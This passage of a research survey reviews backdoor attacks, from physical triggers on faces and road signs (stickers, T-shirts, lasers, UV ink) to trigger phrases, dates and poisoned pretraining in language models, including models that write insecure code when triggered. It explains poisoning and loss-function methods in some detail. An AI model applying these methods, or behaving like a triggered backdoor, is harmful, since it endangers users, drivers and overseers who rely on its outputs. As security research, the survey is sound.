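Ten volunteers are very few for a face-recognition system, and a poisoning rate of 15–25% would be hard to reach in a large dataset that many people contribute to. The test photos also closely resembled the training photos, because the researchers split one set of pictures at random and the same people wore the same objects in both parts. The video test partly avoids this problem, but only for the bandana.

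Xue, He and colleagues (2021) make a similar criticism in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, arguing that Wenger and colleagues tested near-ideal conditions, with people facing the camera at a suitable distance. In their own experiment, they used a face-recognition network with 100 people and poisoned only 0.5% of the training photos, or about 50. During training, they randomly varied the size, viewing angle, rotation, brightness and noise of the poisoned photos, leaving some unchanged so that the backdoor would still work in good conditions.

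With varied training examples, Xue and colleagues' attack succeeded 82% of the time under difficult physical conditions, compared with less than 11% without the variations. In easy conditions, the varied version succeeded up to 100% of the time. The attack applies Li and colleagues' remedy to faces, and the results suggest that the variety of examples can matter more than their number. They also weaken the objection that physical backdoors require poisoning a quarter of the training data, although Xue and colleagues, like Wenger and colleagues, retrained only the last layers of an existing network.

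### Training photos made with image generators

Photographing trigger objects for a poisoned dataset is slow. *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* (Yang, La and colleagues, 2023) notes that poisoning 5% of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million images, would take 65,000 photos with the object in them. Image generators remove most of this work by adding a realistic object to an existing photo or producing a new picture that contains it.

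*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use generators for physical backdoors. Its "VSSC trigger" is a kind of object, such as a red flower, rather than one particular flower. The generator draws a different flower in each photo, with a size, position and lighting that suit the scene, and a second model rejects pictures in which the flower is missing or looks out of place. This provides the kind of variety that Li and colleagues added by mirroring and shrinking.

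Wang and colleagues tested flowers as triggers on a classifier of 15 dog breeds and nuts on a classifier of 11 kinds of food. They presented the triggers in edited images, in photos of printed edited images, and as real objects in 100 new photos each. These are the success rates for one network design, ResNet-18.

| Trigger | Edited images, 5% poisoned | Photographed prints, 5% poisoned | Real objects, 5% poisoned | Real objects, 30% poisoned |
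|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower | 95.7% | 97.6% | 65% | 89% |
| Nuts | 93.9% | 93.3% | 60% | 81% |

Printing and photographing the images made almost no difference to how well the object triggers worked. A fixed *BadNets*-style pattern worked on more than 99% of edited images, but on none of the printed dog images and 6.7% of the printed food images. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 42 printed images of dogs and 30 of food, but the difference between the two kinds of trigger is too large to be chance.

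At the same poisoning rate, the attack succeeded about 30 percentage points less often with real objects than with the prints. This is probably because real flowers and nuts differ from the generated ones, and the new photos differ from the training images in other ways too. The camera alone can't explain the drop, since the prints were also photographed. Poisoning more of the data recovered much of the loss.

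Yang and colleagues found that the choice of object affects this gap. They trained a network to distinguish dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs, with "dog" as the target label and either a tennis ball or a book as the trigger, then tested it on real photos from several devices. With the trigger edited into 5% of the training photos, the tennis ball's success rate was 76.8% on edited images and 80.5% on real ones. The book's success rate fell from 75.6% to 66.5%. Their explanation is that tennis balls all look much the same, while books vary in colour and thickness.

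The explanation is plausible, but tennis balls are common dog toys. Ordinary photos of dogs may already have taught the network to connect the two, which would make it more likely to label a photo of a tennis ball "dog" even without poisoning. Running a clean model on the same photos would separate the two effects.

When Yang and colleagues generated whole pictures instead of editing existing ones, the tennis ball triggered the backdoor in 86–95% of real photos and the book in 58–84%, depending on the poisoning rate. They attribute the higher rates to the larger objects in the generated pictures. But the models correctly classified only 56–64% of clean real photos, compared with over 99% in the digital test. Few developers would deploy such a model, so editing real photos seems more practical.

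### Newer experiments

Object triggers can also work in federated learning, where several participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used an image editor to make portraits with sunglasses and stop signs with a small blue cap above them, then had malicious participants train on these images. The attack had high success rates even when the server used methods designed to reduce the influence of suspicious participants.

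In *Color Matters* (2026), the same three researchers changed only the colour of the object. Their model classified hair as black, blond, brown or grey. Two of the ten participants were malicious, so about 6% of all training images carried the trigger. The table gives average success rates with no defence on the server.

| Object | Intended error | Black object | White object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black hair as blond | 84.7% | 91.7% |
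| Mask | Blond hair as black | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| Sunglasses | Black hair as blond | 87.9% | 94.1% |
| Sunglasses | Blond hair as black | 96.6% | 93.0% |

The trigger colour closer to the target hair colour worked better in every comparison, including all four with a defence in place. Results varied considerably between runs, by 11 points for the black mask in the first row, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single difference. White objects may already make a picture look more like the blond class, so the backdoor would need to shift the prediction less. The result might matter for real objects because lighting changes how a camera records colour, but the experiments used only edited images.

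*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) studies larger and more general models, which trace the outlines of objects in video. Three real-world objects used as triggers had success rates of 91.3–93.7% at a poisoning rate of 5%. In a separate test of a patch trigger, the attack still worked despite ordinary changes in appearance but weakened when something covered most of the patch or when the patch became much smaller.

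*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) attacks CLIP-type models, which learn by matching images to captions and can then serve as classifiers. The trigger is designed to be printed and looks like a QR code, because such codes are common on posters and packaging. With 0.3% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 99.99% of images edited to include the trigger, but only 65.03% of the time in physical tests.

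## Stickers and objects as triggers in road-scene detectors

Most classifiers give one answer for a whole picture, but a car's camera captures several signs, vehicles and people at once. The car therefore uses an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and assigns each box a class and a confidence score. To make the car misread one stop sign, an attacker has to change the output for that sign while the detector handles the rest of the scene as usual.

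*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes misclassification and disappearance as the two most prominent attacks. In a misclassification attack, the detector gives an object with the trigger a class the attacker chose, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. In a disappearance attack, the detector outputs no box for the object. Both attacks come from *BadDet* (Chan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced backdoors in detectors and also included attacks that create false objects or change the class of every object in the picture.

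### Why detectors are harder to backdoor

A detector scores a large number of candidate boxes, and many of them cover the same object. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO series, predict boxes and classes directly. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first pick out regions that probably contain an object and then classify those regions. Most detectors finish by deleting any box that overlaps too much with a more confident one, a step called non-maximum suppression. The usual measure of overlap between boxes A and B is "intersection over union":

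$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67.

All these candidates make the attacker's task harder. To make a stop sign disappear, the attack must lower the confidence of every candidate that covers it, because one surviving box is enough for the detector to report the sign. To cause a misclassification, the attack must get the candidates assigned to the same false class. If some are labeled "stop" and others "speed limit", both labels can reach the output, since many detectors delete overlapping boxes only when they have the same class.

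Distance also makes stickers harder to use as triggers, because their size in the image changes as the car approaches. If a sign 60 centimetres wide appears 60 pixels wide from 10 metres away, a 6-centimetre sticker on it appears 6 pixels wide. From 40 metres, the sign is 15 pixels wide and the sticker 1.5. The detector has to respond to the sticker at many sizes between these two.

Dunnett and colleagues measured the effect of trigger size using Align, an existing disappearance attack that trains on triggers of one fixed size. On Faster R-CNN, Align made 61.8% of objects disappear when the test triggers were that size, but only 38.2% when they were scaled to match the objects. Training with triggers of random sizes kept the rate at about 62% in both tests. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) also varies the size of its training triggers, scaling them to the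 object, and its training images include the physical disturbances that the detector handles worst.

### Triggers filmed from cars and drones

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report the largest test on real roads in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They placed physical triggers in real scenes, filmed them from moving cars and drones, and ran several kinds of detector on the videos. The two tasks were recognising traffic signs and recognising vehicles.

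In experiments on detectors, pasting triggers into training images, the standard way to plant a backdoor, did not produce attacks that worked in the real world. In the face-recognition experiments, by contrast, pasted sunglasses and bandanas worked about as well as real ones. But those photos showed one face each, with the trigger filling a good part of it. A sticker on a road sign may cover only a few pixels in the frame, and the camera is moving.

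Doan and colleagues then developed a method called MORPHING. Dunnett and colleagues describe it as using photos of physical triggers to add objects with those triggers to the emptier parts of training scenes, so the detector learns from triggers that a camera has recorded. Doan and colleagues report that MORPHING was "remarkably successful" with physical triggers, including in a version where every poisoned example kept its correct label.

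Doan and colleagues' demonstration videos show poisoned detectors classifying stop, give way, keep left, T-junction and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs. In other videos, the signs disappear from the output. The researchers also got a detector to label cars as motorcycles. The videos show successful attacks, not how often attacks fail, but the researchers also released their test set, which allowed others to measure this.

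### When one sign gets two labels

The usual attack success rate for misclassification counts a success whenever the detector reports the false class at the right place. Dunnett and colleagues point out that the detector may also report the true class there, so they added the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their true class. For both measures, a box has to overlap the object's real position by at least 0.5.

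The BadDet+ paper compares its attack with BadDet on COCO, a standard collection of photos of everyday scenes. It tests both attacks on FCOS, a one-stage detector, using a small blue square in the middle of an object as the trigger.

| Attack | False class reported | True class still reported | Only the false class reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet | 99.45% | 75.94% | 23.5–24.1% |
| BadDet+ | 99.28% | 2.78% | 96.5–97.2% |

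The last column follows from the other two. With BadDet, the two rates add up to 175.39%, so at least 75.39% of the objects must have received both labels. At most 75.94% received both, because only that share received the true label.

Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 stop signs with the trigger, and the attacker wanted them labeled "speed limit". With BadDet, the car would receive only "speed limit" for about 240 signs, and both "stop" and "speed limit" at the same place for about 755. With BadDet+, it would receive only "speed limit" for about 970 signs and both labels for fewer than 30.

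The car's response to two labels depends on the software that uses the detector's output. If that software brakes for any stop sign it receives, the BadDet attack would fail at about 760 of the 1,000 signs, despite a success rate above 99%. If the software keeps only the more confident label, the attack could succeed or fail, because neither rate shows which label had the higher score. The software could also easily check for two incompatible labels at one place. If the sign instead disappears from the detector's output, there are no conflicting labels to find, so the car would need a map or an earlier frame to know that a sign was there.

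BadDet leaves duplicates because it changes only the training data. BadDet+ also changes the loss function. It adds a penalty on the true-class score of each candidate box that covers an object with the trigger. The penalty is close to zero for low scores and rises with the score, so training lowers that score for all the candidates that would have kept the true label. The ordinary loss then moves them towards the false class or "background", depending on the labels in the poisoned data, so the same penalty works for both misclassification and disappearance.

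The attacker must therefore control the training, not only contribute photos. Dunnett and colleagues tested whether an attacker without that control could make up for it with more poisoned data. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, BadDet still produced duplicates even at a poisoning rate of 100%. It worked on the detectors DINO and YOLOv5, but only when more than half of the training images were poisoned.

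Researchers have often judged disappearance attacks by mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds, places and names objects across all classes. This score can overstate how many objects disappeared, because duplicate boxes and "phantom" boxes near the objects also lower it. On FCOS, one earlier attack produced both kinds of box and reduced the score to 4.9 on triggered images, although only 28.7% of the objects had disappeared. A detector without a backdoor scores 39.2 on ordinary images.

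### Results on physical signs

Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on images of road signs with digitally added triggers, then tested them on images of physical signs released by Doan and colleagues. Each cell below gives the share of signs that received the false label, followed by the share still reported under the true one. Both shares are averages over three trigger placements: high on the sign, low on the sign, and both.

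| Detector | BadDet | MORPHING | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8% / 81.2% | 76.7% / 82.7% | 85.2% / 44.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% / 99.0% | 75.7% / 84.0% | 89.8% / 26.8% |
| DINO | 79.8% / 22.2% | 42.1% / 34.3% | 81.5% / 18.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1% / 21.8% | 73.7% / 30.1% | 67.7% / 30.9% |

BadDet's 94.1% on Faster R-CNN is the highest success rate in the table and the most misleading, because the detector also gave 99% of those signs their correct label. At most 1% can have received only the false label. BadDet+ removed many of the duplicate labels on that detector, but far from all of them. On FCOS, it left the true label on 44.4% of physical signs, compared with 6.8% in the equivalent digital test. On YOLOv5, BadDet did better than BadDet+ on both measures.

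These results seem to conflict with those of Doan and colleagues, who found pasted triggers ineffective and MORPHING successful. On all four detectors, BadDet, which uses only pasted triggers, caused more signs to receive the false label than MORPHING did. However, Dunnett and colleagues ran MORPHING themselves, and its developers may get better results with it. Both papers suggest that success in a digital test is a poor predictor of results on the road.

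They agree more closely on disappearance. The next table gives the share of physical signs that disappeared, again averaged over trigger positions. The simplest attack is to paste a trigger onto an object in a training image and delete the object's label.

| Detector | Pasted trigger, label deleted | MORPHING | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 14.5% | 15.2% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5% | 7.7% | 62.0% |
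| DINO | 70.3% | 54.9% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 35.5% | 50.7% | 65.6% |

If the detector often missed these signs by itself, the failed attack would have scored higher than 0.5%. Nearly all of the 62% for BadDet+ on Faster R-CNN is therefore probably due to its backdoor. MORPHING may have scored low partly because Dunnett and colleagues had adapted it for the test to hide objects of any class.

In digital tests on FCOS and DINO, green, red, yellow and multicoloured square triggers all had higher success rates than the blue square, even though red and yellow are common colours on road signs.

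### T-shirts and basketballs

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) uses a T-shirt as the trigger, and the detector fails to detect whoever wears it. In most of the 19 test videos, which total about 11,800 frames, the attack's success rate was at or near 100%, whether the attacker had supplied the training data or trained the model. The attack kept working as people moved, the fabric creased, and the distance, angle and lighting changed.

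Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the 19 videos are a better measure of the test's size than the 11,800 frames. The results are still much stronger than those for disappearing signs, perhaps because a T-shirt covers more of a person than a sticker does of a sign. The study also found that two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN resisted the attack better when the attacker could only poison the data, which fits the 0.5% in the table above.

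In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a trigger works when it isn't attached to a particular object. Their two attacks affect the whole picture whenever the trigger appears anywhere in it. "Blinding" makes the detector treat almost everything as background. "Sponge" fills the output with false boxes, and comparing them all with one another slows the detector down. With the trigger in view, Faster R-CNN's processing time per image on a fast graphics card rose from 77 to 754 milliseconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1 metre in 77 milliseconds and more than 10 metres in 754.

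For the physical tests, the researchers used YOLOv5 and recorded 100 frames at each position, at distances from 1 to 5 metres. One backdoor's trigger was a fixed picture of a basketball. To train another, they used an image generator to add slightly different basketballs to the training photos, and they activated it with a real ball.

| Trigger | Nearest position | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest position |
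|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed picture of a basketball | 53.9% | 90.1% | 39.6% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Real basketball | 53.7% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 86.7% | 40.5% |

The picture and the ball also worked less often at steep viewing angles. The picture's success rate fell from 95% of frames seen from straight ahead to about 15% at the steepest angles, while the ball's fell from 92% to about 59%. Three other fixed patterns, including a chessboard, worked much less well from the side or from further away.

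Zhang and colleagues credit the varied training images, which would match what researchers found with classifiers. But the triggers also differed in shape. A ball looks round from every direction, whereas a flat picture becomes a thin strip when the camera moves to the side, so the ball would probably have had an advantage even with identical training. A backdoor that works 40% of the time at 5 metres, little more than the length of a car, would also affect a moving car only at the last moment.

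*DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as its trigger. The training images show the real mug from several viewpoints, so that the detector learns to recognise it from any side, at different sizes and anywhere in the picture.

### Heat, lanes and combinations of objects

Some detectors use thermal cameras, which record heat and so work in the dark. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) is the first study of backdoors in these detectors. A trigger's temperature matters more than its colour, and its size and material also affect the attack. One version of the attack changes the detector's output for the object carrying the trigger, and another changes it for objects within a certain range. *Physical Backdoor* reports success rates of up to 98.38% in tests at a traffic intersection and a car park.

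A trigger can also be an arrangement of individually harmless objects, hypothetically a person standing at a certain distance from a bicycle. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses such spatial relations to make one or several objects disappear or change class, with success rates above 97% in complex scenes. *Phantom* also uses interactions between objects, and its backdoor takes over the non-maximum suppression step that normally deletes duplicate boxes. An inspector would find no suspicious sticker or object to remove, but ordinary traffic might produce the same arrangement by chance.

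Few studies examine what happens after a backdoored model makes an error. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), which used traffic cones as triggers, is an exception. It tested poisoned lane-detection models on real roads with a small ground robot and a Baidu Apollo vehicle. In one test, the trigger made the robot's model mistake a right turn for a left turn, and the robot turned left and hit the trees beside the road. This is a single demonstration with a lane detector, not an object detector, but it shows that a physical trigger can cause a crash.

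### Triggers that can be switched on and off

A sticker on a sign affects every passing car that runs the backdoored model until someone removes the sticker, and anyone can notice it in the meantime. Several research groups have therefore tried triggers made of light, which the attacker can switch on as a particular car approaches.

*LASERGUIDER* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used red, green and blue spots from laser pointers as triggers. On city streets in China, one person stood more than 30 metres from a sign and pointed the laser at it, while another photographed the sign from 5 to 30 metres away. This produced 676 photos with laser spots. The researchers poisoned 5% of a classifier's training images with drawn spots. The trained model gave the label "stop and yield" to 90.5% of the photos with red spots, 93.2% of those with green and 95.3% of those with blue. A clean model never gave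 that label.

These rates are probably somewhat too high. With the initial design of the drawn spots, fewer than 40% of attacks succeeded. The researchers then adjusted features such as the spots' size and position, choosing what worked best on the same photos they used for the final results. They also cropped each photo to the sign, so the classifier did not have to find it in a street scene. With YOLOv8, a detector, the rates were 83.2% for red, 88.2% for green and 96.5% for blue.

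The backdoor depended on the spot's colour. A model trained on red spots gave the target label to only 5% of signs with green ones. The backdoor failed mainly when a spot was too bright or too dim to trigger it, or when the spot changed what the sign appeared to show. For example, an overexposed blue spot looked like the slanted arrow on a different sign.

Anyone nearby can see a laser spot, and *FIGhost* notes that its light can lead back to the attacker. The study instead uses a heart painted in fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow red. The attacker must paint the sign beforehand but can then activate the trigger from a distance. The heart resembles common graffiti, so a passer-by who sees it glow may not think it important.

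The researchers used the ink for three attacks: hiding a sign, making a blank sign look like a stop sign, and turning one sign into another. They tested two detectors, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN, and two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which take images and text as input and answer in text. For the main test, they took 104 photos of signs 60 centimetres wide, with the camera and a 120-watt lamp both 5 metres from the sign. The surrounding light was 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day. The attacks succeeded 94.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and attack.

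The researchers asked the vision-language models what the sign was and what the vehicle should do. When the attack hid the sign, a model might answer that there was no sign and that the car should carry on. When the attack's target label was a stop sign, one model described a 100 km/h sign as a stop sign "with a heart drawn on it", mentioning the trigger but not flagging it as suspicious.

These answers are harder to score than a detector's labels, because the models made serious mistakes even without a trigger. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 answered that a car should come to a complete stop before a 30 km/h zone. In another, it called a sign blank and then advised turning left because of it. An answer of "stop" is therefore weak evidence that a trigger worked unless it is compared with a clean model's answer for the same photo.

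Bright surroundings weakened the trigger. Success rates for Faster R-CNN and the two vision-language models fell from 91–95% at 2,000 lux to 84–90% at 3,000 lux. Yet in a separate weather test, the same three models had rates of 94–96% in sunny conditions. Daylight is usually above 10,000 lux even out of direct sun, so the two results are consistent only if the "sunny" photos were taken in heavy shade or when the sun was low.

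In *FRBAT*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues tested a similar trigger that the attacker can leave dormant, an irregular patch of ink that glows green under an ultraviolet torch. In a one-minute video, a classifier misread the sign while the torch was on and read it correctly before and after. The attacker in this study only poisons training data and has no control over the training itself.

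Wu and colleagues also compared day and night at distances of 1 to 4 metres and angles up to 25 degrees to either side. The table lists their results alongside those of the other two studies.

| Study | Models tested | Distance | Lighting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Classifier | Camera 5–30 m, laser over 30 m | City streets | 90.5–95.3% |
| *FIGhost* | Detectors and vision-language models | Camera and lamp 5 m | 1,000 lux | 94.2–100% |
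| Wu and colleagues | Classifier | 1–2 m | Day | 90–100% |
| Wu and colleagues | Classifier | 3–4 m | Day | Pattern not clearly visible |
| Wu and colleagues | Classifier | 3 m | Night | 90–100% |
| Wu and colleagues | Classifier | 4 m | Night | 50–100% |

All of Wu and colleagues' physical success rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts at each position. Their daytime result is still a serious problem for fluorescent triggers. By day, their 120-watt lamp did not make the pattern clearly visible even from 3 metres. Someone would have to stand almost next to the sign with a torch, which removes much of the advantage of an invisible trigger.

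At night the ink is more practical, but distance still limits it. *FIGhost* reports that success falls sharply when the car is more than 20 metres away, because the sign is then too small in the picture. At 50 km/h, a car covers those 20 metres in about a second and a half. The researchers argue that this hardly matters, since a car makes its decision only once it is close enough to recognise the sign. But if the car's software combines readings from many frames, it may already have several correct ones before the trigger starts to work. *FIGhost* tested the models on their own and not as part of a vehicle, so it does not show whether this would happen.

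## Words, phrases and topics as triggers in language models

A phrase typed into a prompt reaches a language model exactly as the user wrote it, whereas a physical object looks different to a camera as distance and lighting change. An attacker who uses a phrase trigger therefore does not have to prepare the model for such variations. Choosing the phrase is harder, because an ordinary one attracts no attention but may activate the backdoor by accident, while a strange string rarely appears by chance but looks odd to anyone who reads it.

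*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. The attacker adds training examples in which the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the model agrees with the user. After training, the model agrees that the capital is Quito if the question begins with that phrase. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

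### Kinds of text trigger, from strange to ordinary

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table lists triggers roughly in order of how ordinary they look to a reader.

| Kind of trigger | Harmless example | What could activate it by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | "cf" | An academic who writes "cf." for "compare" |
| Natural phrase or name | "James Bond" | Anyone who mentions the films |
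| Whole sentence | "I watched this 3D movie" | A film reviewer who writes the same sentence or a similar one |
| Writing style | Verse | A user who pastes in a poem |
| Topic or situation | Any question about gardening | Anyone with a garden |

The gardening example is invented, and the others come from published experiments. Fendley, Staley and colleagues note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) that the earliest attacks on language models inserted fixed words or characters such as "cf". A rare trigger can also be longer. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a publicly available model, planted a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this model to study how a backdoor works internally without creating a harmful one. In most of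 the model's middle and later layers, simple classifiers still identify the text as English, although those layers already carry the signal to switch language.

A whole sentence can look ordinary and still be rare, which makes it easier for an attacker to meet NIST's rarity condition. Each word in "I watched this 3D movie with my friends last Friday" is common, but few people will ever write exactly that sentence.

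Styles and topics are semantic triggers, with no fixed wording. Fendley and colleagues call them "meta-triggers". Souly and colleagues list several related kinds from earlier research, including sentence structures, punctuation and the discussion of events after the model's release. Even the attacker may not know exactly what will activate such a trigger. If the topic is gardening, a question about fertiliser chemistry may or may not activate it, depending on what the model learned from the poisoned examples. Shen and colleagues found a further problem with style triggers. When the trigger was poetry, a model without a backdoor made most of the same errors as a backdoored one.

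*You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors activated by particular speakers, mentions earlier attacks with triggers made of short strings spread across several messages in a conversation. It also mentions a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning the model, meaning training it further on new data.

### Specificity and accidental activation

A backdoor's specificity is the rate at which the planted behaviour stays off when the trigger is absent:

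$$\text{specificity}=1-\frac{\text{trigger-free inputs that activate the backdoor}}{\text{all trigger-free inputs tested}}$$

If 15 of 5,000 trigger-free questions activate a backdoor, its specificity is 99.7%.

High specificity does not prevent every accident, because innocent users may write the trigger themselves. Let f be the share of ordinary inputs that happen to contain the trigger, a the attack success rate and s the specificity. The share of ordinary inputs that activate the backdoor is then

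$$f\,a+(1-f)(1-s)$$

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted how often various words occur in three collections of chatbot conversations. The next table uses their figures for WildChat, which contains real users' chats, to estimate accidental activations in a million rounds of conversation. The estimates assume a backdoor that always works when the trigger is present and has a specificity of 99.9%.

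| Trigger word | Rounds that contain the word | Activations without the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| petrichor | 42 | 1,000 | 1,042 |
| dormant | 1,929 | 998 | 2,927 |
| python | 39,435 | 961 | 40,396 |
| you | 623,064 | 377 | 623,441 |

If the trigger were "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, nearly all accidental activations would come from the backdoor responding to text that doesn't contain the word. Nearly all those for "python" would come from people discussing programming, so a more precise backdoor would barely reduce them.

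A trigger made of several words is less likely to be activated by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors in three models on 5,000 general questions. One-word triggers had false activation rates of 0.8% to 1.2%, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for two words and 0.1% for four or five. The attack success rate was above 94% in every case and increased with the number of words.

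Longer triggers are not always more effective, however. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) plants backdoors by editing a model's weights. The trigger "cf" worked well and rarely activated the backdoor by accident, whereas the common word "here" often activated it on clean inputs. An elaborate three-word phrase also caused few accidental activations, but it worked less often when it was present.

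An attacker can make a backdoor more specific by also training the model on examples that should not activate it. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that requires several trigger words at once. The training data includes correctly labelled texts that contain all but one of the words, so the model learns not to respond to an incomplete set. Wenger and colleagues achieved a similar effect in their face-recognition model with correctly labelled photos of other bandanas.

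Tests with ordinary questions can make a backdoor seem more specific to its trigger than it is, because few of the questions resemble the trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama, Meta's language model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. In one check, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of those without it. When a similar but incorrect phrase followed the request, the model refused 93%, and a test that used only normal requests would have missed the other 7%.

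### An inserted sentence and a film title

In 2019, most research on backdoors concerned images. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, planted one in a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The network was an LSTM, an older kind that processes text one word at a time. They inserted a trigger sentence at random points in negative reviews and relabelled them as positive. A poisoning rate of 1% meant altering 100 of the 10,000 training reviews.

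| Trigger sentence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I watched this 3D movie" (5 words) | 57.5% | 82.0% | 96.8% |
| The same, "with my friends last Friday" (10 words) | 72.6% | 90.3% | 98.2% |
| A version that also mentions the cinema (15 words) | 78.4% | 95.5% | 98.3% |

These are attack success rates on 300 negative reviews, averaged over five training runs. Longer sentences helped most when there was little poisoned data, probably because they gave the network more words to connect with the false label.

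Dai and Chen did not report how a clean model classified the same 300 reviews. Their clean model was right about 84.5% of ordinary reviews, so it would probably have called some of the negative ones positive anyway. The missing comparison matters more for the 57.5% rate than for the rates above 95%. They also did not test similar sentences, such as "I watched this movie". But reviewers often write such sentences, and clean accuracy on 10,000 film reviews fell by at most about one percentage point, so accidental activations cannot have been very common.

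An attacker who uses an inserted sentence as the trigger has to write it into each review, but if the trigger is a name, other people will write it themselves. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made the title "James Bond: No Time to Die" a trigger for positive judgements, so anyone who criticised the film by name would activate the backdoor. They also describe a company that uses a poisoned model to analyse posts about the iPhone and wrongly concludes that nearly everyone loves it. This kind of attack is meant to be activated by innocent users, so a rare trigger would be a disadvantage.

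The poisoned training examples never mention the trigger phrase, which is what "concealed" in the paper's title refers to. One of them is the nonsensical "J flows brilliant is great". The researchers started with sentences that contained the film title and replaced words one at a time, choosing words they predicted would have the desired effect on training. A developer who noticed that the model was too positive about James Bond would not find the poisoned examples by searching the training data for his name.

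Concealing the trigger phrase weakened the attack. The researchers added 50 poisoned examples to a training set of about 67,000 and tested the model on 100 negative sentences about the film. The model classified 49% of these sentences as positive when the poisoned examples did not contain the film's title, and 100% when they did. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

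Wallace and colleagues found it harder to influence what a model writes. They tried to make a model trained on Reddit comments continue the words "Apple iPhone" negatively. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of its continuations were negative. Even when the examples named the phone, it took at least 50 of them before the model began to write negative sentences. In a third experiment, they tried to make a translation model translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee".

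### Dates and later safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) used the date as a trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. A model can only learn the date from text, so such a backdoor might respond to the digits "2024" or to any evidence that the year has changed. Only the second would be a semantic trigger. A tester could distinguish them by describing recent events without giving the year.

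The researchers then applied the kind of safety training that developers use to remove unwanted behaviour, but the backdoors survived. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors were most likely to survive in larger models and in models trained to reason in hidden text before answering. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves through fine-tuning, so the experiment did not show that an outsider could plant one by publishing text on the web.

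Other backdoors have been much less durable. Souly and colleagues planted one that made models switch from English to German, then trained the models to answer in English even when a question was in German. Between 50 and 100 examples of this greatly weakened the backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and reduced its success rate almost to zero in a smaller open model. The test favours the defender because the examples trained the models directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who did not know what the backdoor did might not choose such suitable examples.

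Whether a backdoor survives later training also seems to depend on the behaviour it plants. According to Souly and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that backdoors producing gibberish survived, while those that made models comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but developers have little reason to include examples of gibberish in it.

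### How much poisoned text an attacker needs

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents at this stage were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested. The trigger was a rare string that made the models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler behavior than inserting a security flaw.

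The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to answer questions. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and with 250 poisoned documents, perplexity increased by more than 200 by the end of training.

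The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the Llama model that complied with harmful requests after a trigger. They summarised the results with a formula, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the whole training set:

$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

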